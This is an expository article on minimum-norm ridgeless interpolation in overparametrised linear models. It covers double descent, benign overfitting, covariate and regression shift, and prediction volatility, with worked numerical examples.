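# Ridgeless minimum-norm interpolation in overparametrised linear models, and how it fares when the data change

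## Ridge regression, its zero-penalty limit and the ways data can change

A linear model predicts an outcome by multiplying each measured feature by a coefficient and adding up the products. Ridge regression fits such a model with an added penalty on large coefficients. Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard introduced it to statistics in 1970, and numerical analysts know it as Tikhonov regularisation. If a model has more coefficients than there are observations, infinitely many choices of coefficients can fit every outcome exactly, including its random error. Statisticians call such a fit interpolation. As the ridge penalty shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches the interpolating one with the smallest coefficients, known as the ridgeless or minimum-norm solution.

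Most theory of the minimum-norm solution assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. In practice, prices move, populations differ from place to place, and people keep using models after conditions have changed. How much such changes harm the minimum-norm solution, and whether a positive penalty would have helped, depends on what has changed and in which direction.

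### The linear model and its error

Suppose there are n observations with p features each. Write the features of one observation as a list of numbers, or vector, x = (x₁, …, xₚ). The linear model holds that the outcome is

y = x₁β₁ + … + xₚβₚ + ε, or for short y = x'β + ε.

Here β is the vector of true coefficients, and the prime denotes a transpose, so the product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The noise ε is the part of the outcome that the features do not determine, and it has mean zero and variance σ². The n feature lists form the rows of an n × p matrix X, and the n outcomes form a vector y. The ratio c = p/n measures the size of the model relative to its data, and a model with c above 1 is overparametrised.

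Least squares, which Legendre published in 1805, chooses the coefficient vector b that minimises ‖y − Xb‖². The double bars denote Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares, so this is the sum of squared errors. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) show in their textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* that b minimises this sum exactly when it solves the normal equations X'Xb = X'y, where X' is X with its rows and columns swapped. If p is at most n and no feature is a linear combination of the others, there is one solution. If p exceeds n, there are infinitely many solutions, because at most n of the equations for the p unknowns are independent.

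The data that go into the fit are the training data, and the data on which the model then has to predict are the test data. For an interpolating model the error on the training data is zero however noisy they are, so only the test error is informative. Part of that error, the variance of the test noise, no model could remove. Excess risk is what remains. Let β̂ be the fitted coefficients, β₀ the true coefficients behind the test outcomes, and Σ₀ the table of average products between test features (their covariance matrix, if the features average zero). Then

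excess risk = average of (x₀'β̂ − x₀'β₀)² over test inputs x₀ = (β̂ − β₀)'Σ₀(β̂ − β₀).

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, use this quantity for data that do not change, so β₀ = β and Σ₀ is the training covariance Σ. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, define it for changed data as the model's squared error minus that of the best linear predictor on the new data.

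Testing an interpolating model on new outcomes at the training inputs can give a different error from testing it on new outcomes at new inputs. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) compare the two in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*. At the training inputs, every interpolating model has an excess error of exactly σ², because its prediction there is the noisy training outcome. At new inputs, the excess error of some interpolating models goes to zero as n grows.

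### The ridge estimator

Ridge regression minimises ‖y − Xb‖²/n + λ‖b‖². The first term is the average squared miss. The second is the squared length of the coefficient vector times a number λ, the ridge penalty, which the analyst chooses. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives an explicit answer:

β̂(λ) = (X'X/n + λI)⁻¹X'y/n.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. X'y/n is a list of p numbers, each the average product of one feature with the outcome. X'X/n holds the average products of the features with each other. Taking its inverse, which is the matrix counterpart of dividing by a number, corrects for overlap between features, so that two nearly identical features do not both get full credit. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so adding λI adds λ to each diagonal entry. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) describes this as adding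 a ridge on the diagonal. When p exceeds n, X'X has no inverse, but adding any positive λ to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible.

Many texts leave out the division by n, so their λ is n times as large for the same fit. With 100 observations, a penalty of 0.01 on the scale above is 1 on theirs. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026) warn of this factor in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* when they compare their formula with an earlier paper's.

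What the penalty does becomes visible through the singular value decomposition, a way of writing any table X as UDV'. The columns of V are perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in the space of features. The matching columns of U are patterns u₁, u₂, … across the n observations. D holds one non-negative number d for each direction, large where the training inputs spread widely and zero where they do not extend at all. Put s = d²/n, the average squared extent of the training inputs along a direction. Substituting UDV' into the ridge formula turns it into a sum over the directions with d above zero:

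β̂(λ) = sum of [s/(s + λ)] · (u'y/d) · v.

The factor u'y/d is the coefficient an unpenalised fit would give that direction. Ridge regression multiplies it by s/(s + λ), a number between zero and one. With λ = 0.1, a direction with s = 10 keeps 99% of its coefficient, one with s = 0.1 keeps half, and one with s = 0.001 keeps about 1%. The unpenalised coefficient is also least reliable in the weak directions, because dividing by a small d magnifies any noise in y.

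### Letting the penalty go to zero

As λ goes to zero, s/(s + λ) goes to one for every direction with s > 0. Directions with s = 0 have no term in the sum at any positive λ, so their coefficients are zero and remain zero in the limit.

A more compact form of the limit follows from an identity that anyone can check by multiplying out both sides:

(X'X/n + λI)X' = X'(XX'/n + λI).

Moving the two brackets to opposite sides gives a second version of the ridge estimator, β̂(λ) = X'(XX'/n + λI)⁻¹y/n. The new inverse involves XX', an n-by-n table of products between observations, in place of the p-by-p table of products between features. When p exceeds n, XX' has an inverse of its own, provided that no observation's feature list is a combination of the others. Nothing then prevents λ from going to zero, and the factors of n cancel:

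β̂ = X'(XX')⁻¹y.

This vector interpolates, because Xβ̂ = XX'(XX')⁻¹y = y. It is also the shortest vector that does. Let b be any other exact fit and let g = b − β̂ be the difference. Both vectors reproduce y, so Xg = 0. Now β̂ has the form X'a, with a = (XX')⁻¹y, and therefore β̂'g = a'Xg = 0: the difference is perpendicular to β̂. By Pythagoras,

‖b‖² = ‖β̂‖² + ‖g‖²,

which is larger than ‖β̂‖² unless g is zero.

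Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure behind the training of neural networks, can reach the minimum-norm solution without an explicit penalty on the norm. It starts from some b and repeatedly adds a small multiple t of X'(y − Xb), which moves b in the direction that reduces the squared misses fastest. Hastie and colleagues prove that it converges to the minimum-norm solution if it starts from b = 0 and t is no larger than 1/d² for the largest d. Every step adds a combination of the rows of X, so b is always such a combination. The steps converge to a least-squares solution, and the minimum-norm solution is the only one that is a combination of the rows.

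### One observation, two features

The smallest possible case has n = 1 and p = 2. Let the observation have features x = (1, 2) and outcome y = 5. Any coefficients on the line b₁ + 2b₂ = 5 fit this observation exactly. Here XX' = 1² + 2² = 5, so the minimum-norm solution is (1, 2) · 5/5 = (1, 2), which has length √5, about 2.24.

The pair (5, 0) fits equally well and has length 5. It differs from the minimum-norm solution by (4, −2), which is perpendicular to (1, 2) because 4 − 4 = 0, so the squared lengths satisfy 25 = 5 + 20. At a new input (1, 0), the minimum-norm solution predicts 1 and the other fit predicts 5. At (0, 1), they predict 2 and 0. They agree only when the input is a multiple of (1, 2).

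Some exact fits are much worse. For example, the pair (1005, −500) also gives 5 at the training point, but it predicts 1005 at (1, 0). Patil and colleagues observe that degrees of freedom, the classical measure of a model's complexity, cannot be used to distinguish these fits because it equals n for every interpolating model.

A positive penalty shrinks the solution towards the origin along the direction (1, 2). That direction has s = 5, so λ = 1 multiplies the coefficients by 5/6 and the fitted value drops from 5 to about 4.17. Gradient descent started at the origin moves along the same line in the opposite direction. With t = 0.1 it goes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), halving the remaining gap each time. If it started at (5, 0) it would never move, because the error there is already zero, so the solution it reaches depends on the starting point as well as the procedure.

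The minimum-norm solution can be wrong even when the data have no noise. Suppose that the true coefficients are (3, 1), which fit the observation exactly because 3 + 2 = 5. The minimum-norm solution, (1, 2), is then off by (−2, 1). A single observation gives no information about the component of the coefficients perpendicular to it, so setting that component to zero is a guess.

### Two ways for the data to change

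The formula for excess risk contains two quantities that belong to the test data, Σ₀ and β₀. Either can differ from its training counterpart. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, name the possibilities as follows:

- Covariate shift: the distribution of the inputs changes, and the distribution of the outcome at any given input stays the same. In the linear model, Σ₀ differs from Σ while β₀ = β.
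- Regression shift: the inputs keep their distribution, and the relationship between inputs and outcome changes. In the linear model, β₀ differs from β while Σ₀ = Σ.

They call it joint shift when both happen at once. They also count a change in the noise level as regression shift, but such a change alone doesn't affect excess risk, because excess risk leaves out the noise in the test outcomes.

In the two-feature example, covariate shift and regression shift can each raise or lower the excess risk. Suppose the training observation comes from a population in which the two features have mean zero and vary independently with variance 1. On test data from the same population, the coefficient error of (−2, 1) gives an excess risk of 4 + 1 = 5. Covariate shift lowers this to 4 if only the first feature varies in the test data, to 1 if only the second does, and to zero if the test inputs are all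 multiples of (1, 2). It raises the excess risk to 37 if the first feature has variance 9 in the test data and the second still has variance 1. Under regression shift, the inputs keep their original distribution but the true coefficients change. If they change from (3, 1) to (−3, −1), the coefficient error becomes (4, 3) and the excess risk rises to 25. If they change to (1, 2) instead, the excess risk falls to zero.

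*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with two social platforms that carry different mixes of posts, although a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on both. For regression shift, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a city-centre apartment whose price could have dropped sharply with COVID-19 although the apartment itself had not changed. A model trained on earlier prices would have given wrong predictions for familiar inputs.

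The kind of change to expect depends on the field. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the inputs dominate in computer vision, where people label pictures consistently. Changes in the relationship between inputs and outcome are common in tables of social or economic data, because such tables lack relevant variables. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) constructs an example in which a model trained on data from West Virginia, without a column for education, performs worse in Maryland. The coefficients on the recorded features partly stand in for education, which is distributed differently in the two states. A change in the distribution of an unrecorded variable can therefore look like a change in the relationship.

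Terminology varies a good deal between papers. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (Coqueret and Laguerre, 2025), a study of stock-market forecasting, calls regression shift "posterior drift" and gives "concept drift" as a synonym. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses "X shift" or "covariate shift", and "Y|X shift" (read "Y given X") or "concept shift". It calls the training data the source domain and the test data the target domain.

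Chen and Xia also raise a difficulty with the distinction itself. If some test inputs fall where the training distribution puts no data, the training relationship at those inputs is undefined, so there is no definite answer to whether it has changed. The linear model avoids this problem by assuming that β fixes the expected outcome at every input, including those that never occur in training. This is justified only to the extent that the relationship stays linear far from the training data.

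### Why the zero-penalty case drew attention

For most of ridge regression's history, few statisticians would have recommended removing the penalty in a model with more features than observations. Interest in doing so came from work on neural networks. Hastie and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in March 2019, start from a 2016 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained state-of-the-art networks to fit their training data exactly, even after replacing the labels with random ones. Networks flexible enough to do this often predict well on new data, although a model that fits noise would usually be expected to predict badly.

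Minimum-norm least squares is simple enough that we can calculate what happens in such cases, and it has a direct link to networks. If a network has so many parameters that training moves them only slightly from their random starting values, its output is close to a linear function of those changes. Gradient descent then leads to the interpolating solution with the smallest total change, for the reason given above. Hastie and colleagues caution that the correspondence holds only in this "lazy" regime, since networks outside it also learn their features as they train.

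The calculations showed, surprisingly, that test error can fall again as a model grows past p = n (double descent), that interpolating noisy data can do little harm (benign overfitting), and that the best ridge penalty is sometimes zero or even negative. But Coqueret and Laguerre point out that work on double descent usually assumes that the same process generates the training and test data.

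## What the minimum-norm solution keeps of signal and noise when nothing changes

When training and test data come from the same source, the minimum-norm solution makes two kinds of error. It misses part of the true coefficients, and it absorbs noise from the training outcomes. Putting y = Xβ + ε into the formula β̂ = X'(XX')⁻¹y separates the two:

β̂ = Pβ + X'(XX')⁻¹ε, where P = X'(XX')⁻¹X.

The matrix P projects a vector onto the n directions that the training observations span. It leaves any combination of the observations' feature lists unchanged and turns any vector perpendicular to all of them into zero. So the solution keeps the part of β inside those n directions and loses the rest. In the earlier example with one observation (1, 2) and true coefficients (3, 1), Pβ is (1, 2), which is the solution found there. The second term is the minimum-norm fit to the noise alone. If noise had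 raised that single outcome from 5 to 6, the solution would have been (1.2, 2.4), with (0.2, 0.4) of that coming from the noise.

The coefficient error β̂ − β is therefore −(I − P)β plus the noise term. Because the noise has mean zero, the product of the two parts averages to nothing, and Hastie and colleagues write the excess risk, averaged over the training noise, as

β'(I − P)Σ(I − P)β + σ² tr[(XX')⁻¹XΣX'(XX')⁻¹],

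where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Statisticians call the first term squared bias and the second variance. The first is the missed signal, and the second is the absorbed noise, which doesn't depend on β.

### Features with equal variances

Both terms simplify if the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so that Σ = I. The missed signal is then the squared length of the part of β that P removes. If the features are also normally distributed, the n training directions have no preferred orientation in the p-dimensional space. The p diagonal entries of P sum to n, so by symmetry each averages n/p, and P keeps n/p of the squared length of β on average. The missed signal therefore averages (1 − n/p)‖β‖², or (1 − 1/c)‖β‖².

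The absorbed noise is σ² tr[(XX')⁻¹]. Each diagonal entry of XX' is a sum of p squares and averages p. If XX' were exactly p times the identity, the trace would be n/p = 1/c. But the entries off the diagonal, though individually small, are numerous. They stretch XX' in some directions and compress it in others, and taking the inverse magnifies the compressed directions by more than it shrinks the stretched ones. For normal features the exact average is n/(p − n − 1), which follows from a standard identity that Patil and colleagues use in their work on model complexity. When n and p are both large, this is close to 1/(c − 1). For c above 1, then,

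excess risk ≈ (1 − 1/c)‖β‖² + σ²/(c − 1).

In 2019 Hastie and colleagues proved that the excess risk converges to this formula as n and p grow at a fixed ratio. Their proof requires independent features with mean zero, variance 1 and a finite moment of order slightly above four, but the features need not be normal. When c < 1, ordinary least squares misses no signal and its excess risk converges to σ²c/(1 − c).

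### Double descent

With ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the two formulas give the following values.

| c = p/n | Missed signal | Absorbed noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

The zero predictor, which always predicts zero, has an excess risk of 1 throughout. The error of least squares grows without limit as p approaches the interpolation threshold p = n, then falls again beyond it. Double descent is named for this second fall.

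The fall comes entirely from the noise term. At p = n only one coefficient vector fits the data exactly, and it has to reproduce the noise even if that requires very large entries. With more features there are many exact fits, and the smallest of them reproduces the same noise with a smaller norm. Between c = 1.1 and c = 2 the absorbed noise drops by 2.25, while the missed signal grows by only 0.41. Beyond c = 2 little absorbed noise remains, and the missed signal grows faster than the noise term falls.

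The benefit of the second descent depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, ‖β‖²/σ², which is 4 here. The minimum-norm solution beats the zero predictor only when c exceeds 4/(4 − 1), about 1.33, and its error beyond the threshold is lowest at c = √4/(√4 − 1) = 2. Even there, the error is 0.75, three times the error at c = 0.5. If σ² is at least as large as ‖β‖², the minimum-norm solution is worse than the zero predictor at every c above 1.

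That comparison is a little unfair to large models, however. It holds ‖β‖² fixed while p grows, so each row of the table describes a different problem, in which every feature that matters is already in the model. An analyst who adds features to a model usually hopes to capture signal that was missing. Hastie and colleagues cover this case by letting the measured features carry only a share κ of the signal. With independent features, the omitted ones act as additional noise. For a total signal of 1 and c above 1, the excess risk becomes

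(1 − κ) + κ(1 − 1/c) + (1 − κ + σ²)/(c − 1).

Suppose σ² is still 0.25 and the omitted share 1 − κ falls as 1/(1 + c) when the model grows. Least squares with fewer features than observations then never beats the zero predictor. The lowest error over all model sizes is 0.94, barely better than predicting zero, and it occurs at c of about 6, well past the threshold.

Double descent also looks less strange if model complexity is measured by something other than the number of coefficients. Classical degrees of freedom cannot tell interpolating models apart, so Patil and colleagues (2024) use a measure based on the gap between test error and training error. Their measure is the number of features an ordinary least-squares model, fitted to n observations, would need to show the same gap. When both models train on pure noise with equal-variance features and n = 100, their formula gives the minimum-norm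 solution about 91 degrees of freedom for c = 1.1, 59 for c = 2 and 41 for c = 10. They prove that this decline beyond the threshold also holds for general Σ. A second version of the measure also counts the missed signal. With the signal and noise of the table, it gives about 91, 76 and 80 for the same values of c, so it rises again at large c, much as the excess risk does.

### The hidden penalty

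Real features rarely have equal variances. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the variances of the inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and let βᵢ be the component of β along direction i. (In the ridge formula, s stood for the same kind of quantity measured in the training sample. Here sᵢ belongs to the population.) The excess risk now depends on how the sᵢ and the βᵢ line up, and a single number μ captures most of the effect. At λ = 0 it is the solution of

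n = Σᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + μ),

where this Σᵢ means a sum over all directions. The right-hand side equals p at μ = 0 and falls steadily towards zero as μ rises, so whenever p exceeds n there is exactly one positive solution. If all variances are 1, the equation reads n = p/(1 + μ), and μ = c − 1.

Cheng and Montanari (2024), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, explain μ through a simpler problem with the same excess risk. In that problem, the analyst knows Σ exactly, observes each direction separately with independent noise, and runs ridge regression with penalty μ, which keeps a fraction sᵢ/(sᵢ + μ) of the coefficient in direction i. The minimum-norm solution therefore predicts as if it had a positive penalty, even though its explicit penalty is zero. With equal variances and c = 2, μ is 1 and the fraction kept is one half, which agrees with n/p. A positive λ changes the left-hand side of the equation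 to n(1 − λ/μ) and increases μ.

Write K for the sum of the squared fractions, Σᵢ sᵢ²/(sᵢ + μ)². The excess risk is then approximately

[μ² Σᵢ sᵢβᵢ²/(sᵢ + μ)² + σ²K/n] / (1 − K/n).

The numerator contains the missed signal and the absorbed noise of the simpler problem. Dividing by the denominator increases both, because signal that the model misses in the training data disturbs the remaining coefficients as noise would. In Cheng and Montanari's version, the noise variance of the simpler problem is σ² plus the excess risk itself. Setting every sᵢ to 1 gives K = n/c and recovers the formula for equal variances.

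In a later version of their 2019 paper, Hastie and colleagues proved approximations of this kind for finite n and p, assuming that p/n stays within fixed limits and away from 1, and that no sᵢ is close to zero. However, they bound the error by a fixed amount, which can be larger than the excess risk when that risk is small. Cheng and Montanari bound the error as a fraction of each term, and allow p to be far larger than n or even infinite. For infinitely many directions with slowly declining variances, their zero-penalty result covers only the noise term, but their simulations suggest that the formula is also accurate for the missed signal.

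### Benign overfitting

With equal variances, a large model absorbs little noise but misses nearly all the signal. Unequal variances can prevent this loss of signal. Suppose there are n = 100 observations, 10 strong directions with variance 1, and 10,000 weak directions with variance 0.001, and that all the signal lies in the strong directions, with ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.25 as before.

Solving the equation for μ gives about 0.109. The solution keeps 90% of the coefficient in each strong direction and 0.9% in each weak one. Missed signal contributes about 0.011 to the excess risk and absorbed noise about 0.025, for a total of about 0.035. With equal variances and the same n and p, the excess risk would be 0.99. In both cases the model fits all 100 training outcomes exactly, including the noise.

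The weak directions produce this result by acting as a penalty on the strong ones. Their contribution to XX' is close to the identity matrix times their total variance, which is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The ridge estimator, X'(XX'/n + λI)⁻¹y/n, adds nλ to the diagonal of XX', so adding 10 has the same effect on the strong coefficients as a ridge penalty of 10/100 = 0.1. The weak coefficients then fit the residual left by the shrunken strong coefficients, which makes the fit exact. On new inputs, the small contributions from the weak directions are unrelated to one another and largely cancel.

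This works only if the signal lies in the high-variance directions. If the signal is instead in the low-variance directions, scaled so that the zero predictor still has an excess risk of 1, the minimum-norm solution's excess risk rises to about 1.10, which is worse than predicting zero.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out which sets of variances make overfitting benign, in the strict sense that the excess risk goes to zero as n grows. They use two measures of how many directions effectively remain after setting aside the k strongest:

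rₖ = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹥ₖ₎ sᵢ)/sₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹥ₖ₎ sᵢ)²/Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹥ₖ₎ sᵢ².

If the remaining variances are all equal, both simply count the directions. If a few of them dominate, both are much smaller than the count. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where b is a constant that depends only on the tails of the feature distribution. The split at k* separates strong directions from weak ones. With s₁ scaled to 1 and ‖β‖ bounded, overfitting is benign if three ratios go to zero:

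- r₀/n, so that the total variance, measured against the strongest direction, is small relative to the sample. This controls the missed signal.
- k*/n, so that there are few strong directions compared with observations.
- n/R_{k*}, so that the weak directions are effectively far more numerous than the observations.

The second and third conditions concern the noise. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the absorbed noise lies within constant factors of σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}), so both conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. For the result to hold for every β of a given length, the first condition is also necessary, up to a logarithmic factor. In the example, r₀ is 20, k* is 10 and R₁₀ is 10,000 (for any b between 0.2 and 100). The expression then equals σ²(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.11σ², and the formula with μ gives 0.098σ². If the variances are all equal, r₀ equals p and the first condition fails.

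These requirements are hard to meet together, because the total variance must be small while the weak variances decline slowly enough that many of them count. For a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, only a very narrow range of decline rates meets both. Bartlett and colleagues consider variances that decline as 1/(kᵃ(log k)ᵇ), with b now an exponent, and find benign overfitting only if a is exactly 1 and b is above 1. Even then, the noise term can fall slowly. Cheng and Montanari show that, with a small penalty that shrinks as n grows, the noise term in this case falls in proportion to 1/log n, so going from a thousand observations to a million would only halve it. If a is above 1, the noise term levels off at a positive value. In 2022, Mallinar and others named this outcome tempered overfitting, which lies between benign and catastrophic.

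Overfitting can be benign under much broader conditions when the dimension is high but finite. Bartlett and colleagues start from variances that decline exponentially and add a small equal variance to each of p directions, as independent measurement noise in every feature would. Overfitting is then benign exactly when p grows faster than n and the total added variance is small relative to n, though not exponentially small. The variances of the strong directions can decline arbitrarily fast, because the measurement noise supplies the weak directions.

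Data of this kind can arise when many features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables. Hastie and colleagues analyse a model in which the outcome depends on such hidden variables, and each feature is a mixture of them plus its own noise. With 20 hidden variables and 4,000 features, their model has 20 directions of variance 201 and 3,980 of variance 1, and β lies entirely in the high-variance directions. Each additional feature helps average out the measurement noise. For the parameter values they examine, the excess risk falls steadily as c rises above 1 and does not rise again later, as it does in the table.

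Bartlett and colleagues' theorem concerns the Euclidean norm and inputs built from independent components with light tails. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that for other norms, whether benign overfitting occurs at all can depend on whether the inputs are normally distributed. One example is the interpolating fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients.

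### Dependent errors and the test distribution

The formulas so far also assume that the errors of different observations are independent and have the same variance, which is often false for data collected over time or in groups. Lee and Lee (2024), in *Prediction Risk and Estimation Risk of the Ridgeless Least Squares Estimator*, show that the average absorbed noise equals the average variance of the errors times a factor that depends only on the features, so correlations between errors do not affect it. For example, if each error is half the previous one plus an independent shock of variance 0.25, then each error has variance 0.25/(1 − 0.5²), about 0.33, and the average absorbed noise is the same as for independent errors with that variance.

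The proof requires the errors to be independent of the features. It also requires the distribution of X to stay the same when the observations are rotated into one another, which holds for independent normal observations with mean zero. Under this symmetry, the effect of the errors depends only on their total variance, not on their pattern across observations. Features that persist over time, as many economic series do, break this condition. Lee and Lee expect the result to hold approximately in such cases but leave the question open.

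They also tried it on US survey data, predicting average log wages for groups of California graduates using between 209 and 2,182 features and 1,415 training groups. They added artificial noise to the training wages and varied how much of it was common to groups with the same field of study, while holding its variance constant. The test errors were almost identical however much of the noise was shared, especially when p exceeded n. This is encouraging, though they drew the noise only once.

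All of these results assume that the test data come from the training distribution. Patil and colleagues, in their work on out-of-distribution prediction, call the error under this assumption in-distribution risk. In the example with 10,000 weak directions, the low excess risk depends on this assumption in two ways. The absorbed noise adds little error because new inputs vary as little along the weak directions as the training inputs did, and the strong coefficients are useful because the outcome still depends on the strong directions in the same way.

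## Why a small norm makes predictions less volatile

Prediction volatility measures how much predictions move from one input to the next. A coefficient vector with a small norm limits this volatility. Unlike excess risk, which measures how far predictions are from the truth, volatility depends only on the fitted coefficients and the new inputs, so the limit still holds if the true relationship changes after training.

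### Coefficient length and the spread of predictions

Suppose new inputs x₀ have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ₀. After training, β̂ is a fixed list of numbers, and the variance of the prediction x₀'β̂ over new inputs is

variance of predictions = β̂'Σ₀β̂ ≤ sₘₐₓ‖β̂‖².

Here sₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ₀, which is the variance of the new inputs along the direction in which they vary most. The prediction variance is the sum of the squared components of β̂ along the eigenvectors of Σ₀, each multiplied by the variance of the new inputs along that eigenvector. None of those variances exceeds sₘₐₓ, so volatility, which is the square root of the prediction variance, is at most √sₘₐₓ times the length of β̂.

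The earlier example has one observation, (1, 2), with outcome 5. If both features vary independently with variance 1, volatility equals the length of the coefficient vector. It is 2.24 for the minimum-norm solution (1, 2), 5 for (5, 0) and about 1,120 for (1005, −500), although all three fit the training observation exactly.

But the inequality gives only an upper bound, so the exact fit with the smallest norm is not always the least volatile. If the first feature has a variance of 0.01 in the new data, the volatility of (5, 0) drops to 0.5, while that of (1, 2) is still about 2.

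Prediction volatility is how much a fitted model's predictions vary with the inputs. It differs from the variance in the bias-variance decomposition, which describes how much β̂ would change if the training noise were different. For example, a model that always predicts the average training outcome has no prediction volatility, but its prediction would change with a new training sample. The true coefficients are the same in every sample, but their predictions should vary with the inputs.

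The prediction variance of the minimum-norm solution, averaged over the training noise, is (Pβ)'Σ₀(Pβ) plus the variance from the noise it has fitted, where Pβ is the part of the signal that the solution keeps. So predictions can be volatile because the model has learned a strong signal or because it has fitted a lot of noise, and one can't tell which from the volatility alone.

With equal-variance features (Σ = Σ₀ = I), both parts have simple averages. P keeps a share 1/c of the squared length of β, and the absorbed noise is σ²/(c − 1). For c above 1 and large n and p, therefore,

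average of ‖β̂‖² ≈ ‖β‖²/c + σ²/(c − 1).

Hastie and colleagues state this limit under the same conditions as their formula for the excess risk. With ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the standard deviation of predictions is about 1.85 at c = 1.1, 0.87 at c = 2 and 0.36 at c = 10. Predictions from the true coefficients would have a standard deviation of 1. Noise accounts for 73% of the prediction variance at c = 1.1 and 22% at c = 10.

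For unequal variances, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, derive a matching formula. In terms of the hidden penalty μ from the previous section, it simplifies to

average of ‖β̂‖² ≈ Σᵢ sᵢβᵢ²/(sᵢ + μ) + σ²/μ.

The noise thus adds σ²/μ to the squared length, whatever the individual variances are. In the benign example with 10 strong and 10,000 weak directions, μ is about 0.109, so noise contributes 2.30 to a total squared length of about 3.20. The length is 1.79, but the volatility on data like the training data is only about 0.92, because most of the length lies in the weak directions, where inputs hardly vary. If new inputs had variance 1 in every direction, the volatility would equal the length, 1.79.

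### Why more features shorten the solution

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, attribute the fall in volatility to the growing number of exact fits. With more features, more coefficient vectors reproduce the training outcomes, so the shortest of them can be shorter, which acts as shrinkage.

Adding features never increases the norm of the minimum-norm solution. The old solution, with a coefficient of zero for each new feature, still fits every outcome, so the new minimum-norm solution cannot have a larger norm. This holds for each training sample separately, whether or not the new features are related to the outcome.

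Suppose the one-observation example gains a third feature with the value 2. The observation becomes (1, 2, 2), XX' rises from 5 to 9, and the solution is (5/9) · (1, 2, 2), or about (0.56, 1.11, 1.11). Its length falls from 2.24 to 1.67. A ridge penalty of λ = 4 on the original two features would give the same first two coefficients, because it also changes the denominator from 5 to 9. But the ridge fit would predict 2.78 at the training point instead of 5. In the larger model, the third feature contributes the remaining 2.22, so the fit stays exact.

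This shrinkage affects both useful and useless coefficients. If the outcome really depended on the first feature with a coefficient of 1, the larger model would have nearly halved that coefficient because it includes another feature that may be irrelevant.

The solution's length also depends on the units of the features. If the third feature had the value 100 instead of 2, the solution's length would be only 0.05, with nearly all of it in the third coefficient. But if that feature had a standard deviation of 100 in new data, predictions would have a standard deviation of about 5. A short vector therefore guarantees steady predictions only if no direction of the new inputs has a very large variance, which is why sₘₐₓ appears in the upper bound.

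### Low volatility without accuracy

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that double descent does not mean that larger models always generalise better. An identity that Kelly and colleagues use makes it possible to see why. If predictions and outcomes have mean zero,

squared error = outcome variance − 2 × (covariance of prediction and outcome) + prediction variance.

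This is the expansion of the average of (y₀ − x₀'β̂)². Kelly and colleagues consider an investor whose position in the stock market equals the predicted return. The covariance term is then the investor's expected profit, and they call the last term leverage because it measures the size of the positions.

With equal-variance features, the average covariance is ‖β‖²/c above the threshold and ‖β‖² below it. For ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the outcome variance is 1.25, and the identity gives these values:

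| c = p/n | Covariance with outcome | Prediction variance | Squared error | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 3.25 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 3.41 | 2.84 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.18 | 0.25 |

Subtracting the test noise of 0.25 from the squared error gives the excess risk from the previous section. The zero predictor has a squared error of 1.25, because its prediction variance and its covariance with the outcome are both zero. A model has a lower error only if the variance of its predictions is less than twice their covariance with the outcome.

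At c = 10, the predictions are the least volatile in the table and the least correlated with the outcome. Their volatility is low mainly because the model has dropped nine-tenths of the signal's squared length.

The comparison between c = 1.1 and c = 10 is the most instructive in the table, and I think the only surprising one.

The larger model has less than half the squared error of the smaller one, yet its predictions are less closely related to the outcome. The smaller model's predictions are mostly too large. Multiplying them all by 0.27 would reduce its squared error to 1.01, below the larger model's 1.18. Similarly, Kelly and colleagues note that when a model has a single coefficient, an estimate many times too large can make the squared error worse than that of predicting zero without affecting the predictions' correlation with the true expected outcome.

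Wang and colleagues express the excess risk as a function of the norm. For equal-variance features and c above 1, the risk is lowest when ‖β̂‖² equals ‖β‖² − σ², provided that this is positive. In the table that value is 0.75, reached at c = 2, and solutions with a larger or smaller norm predict worse.

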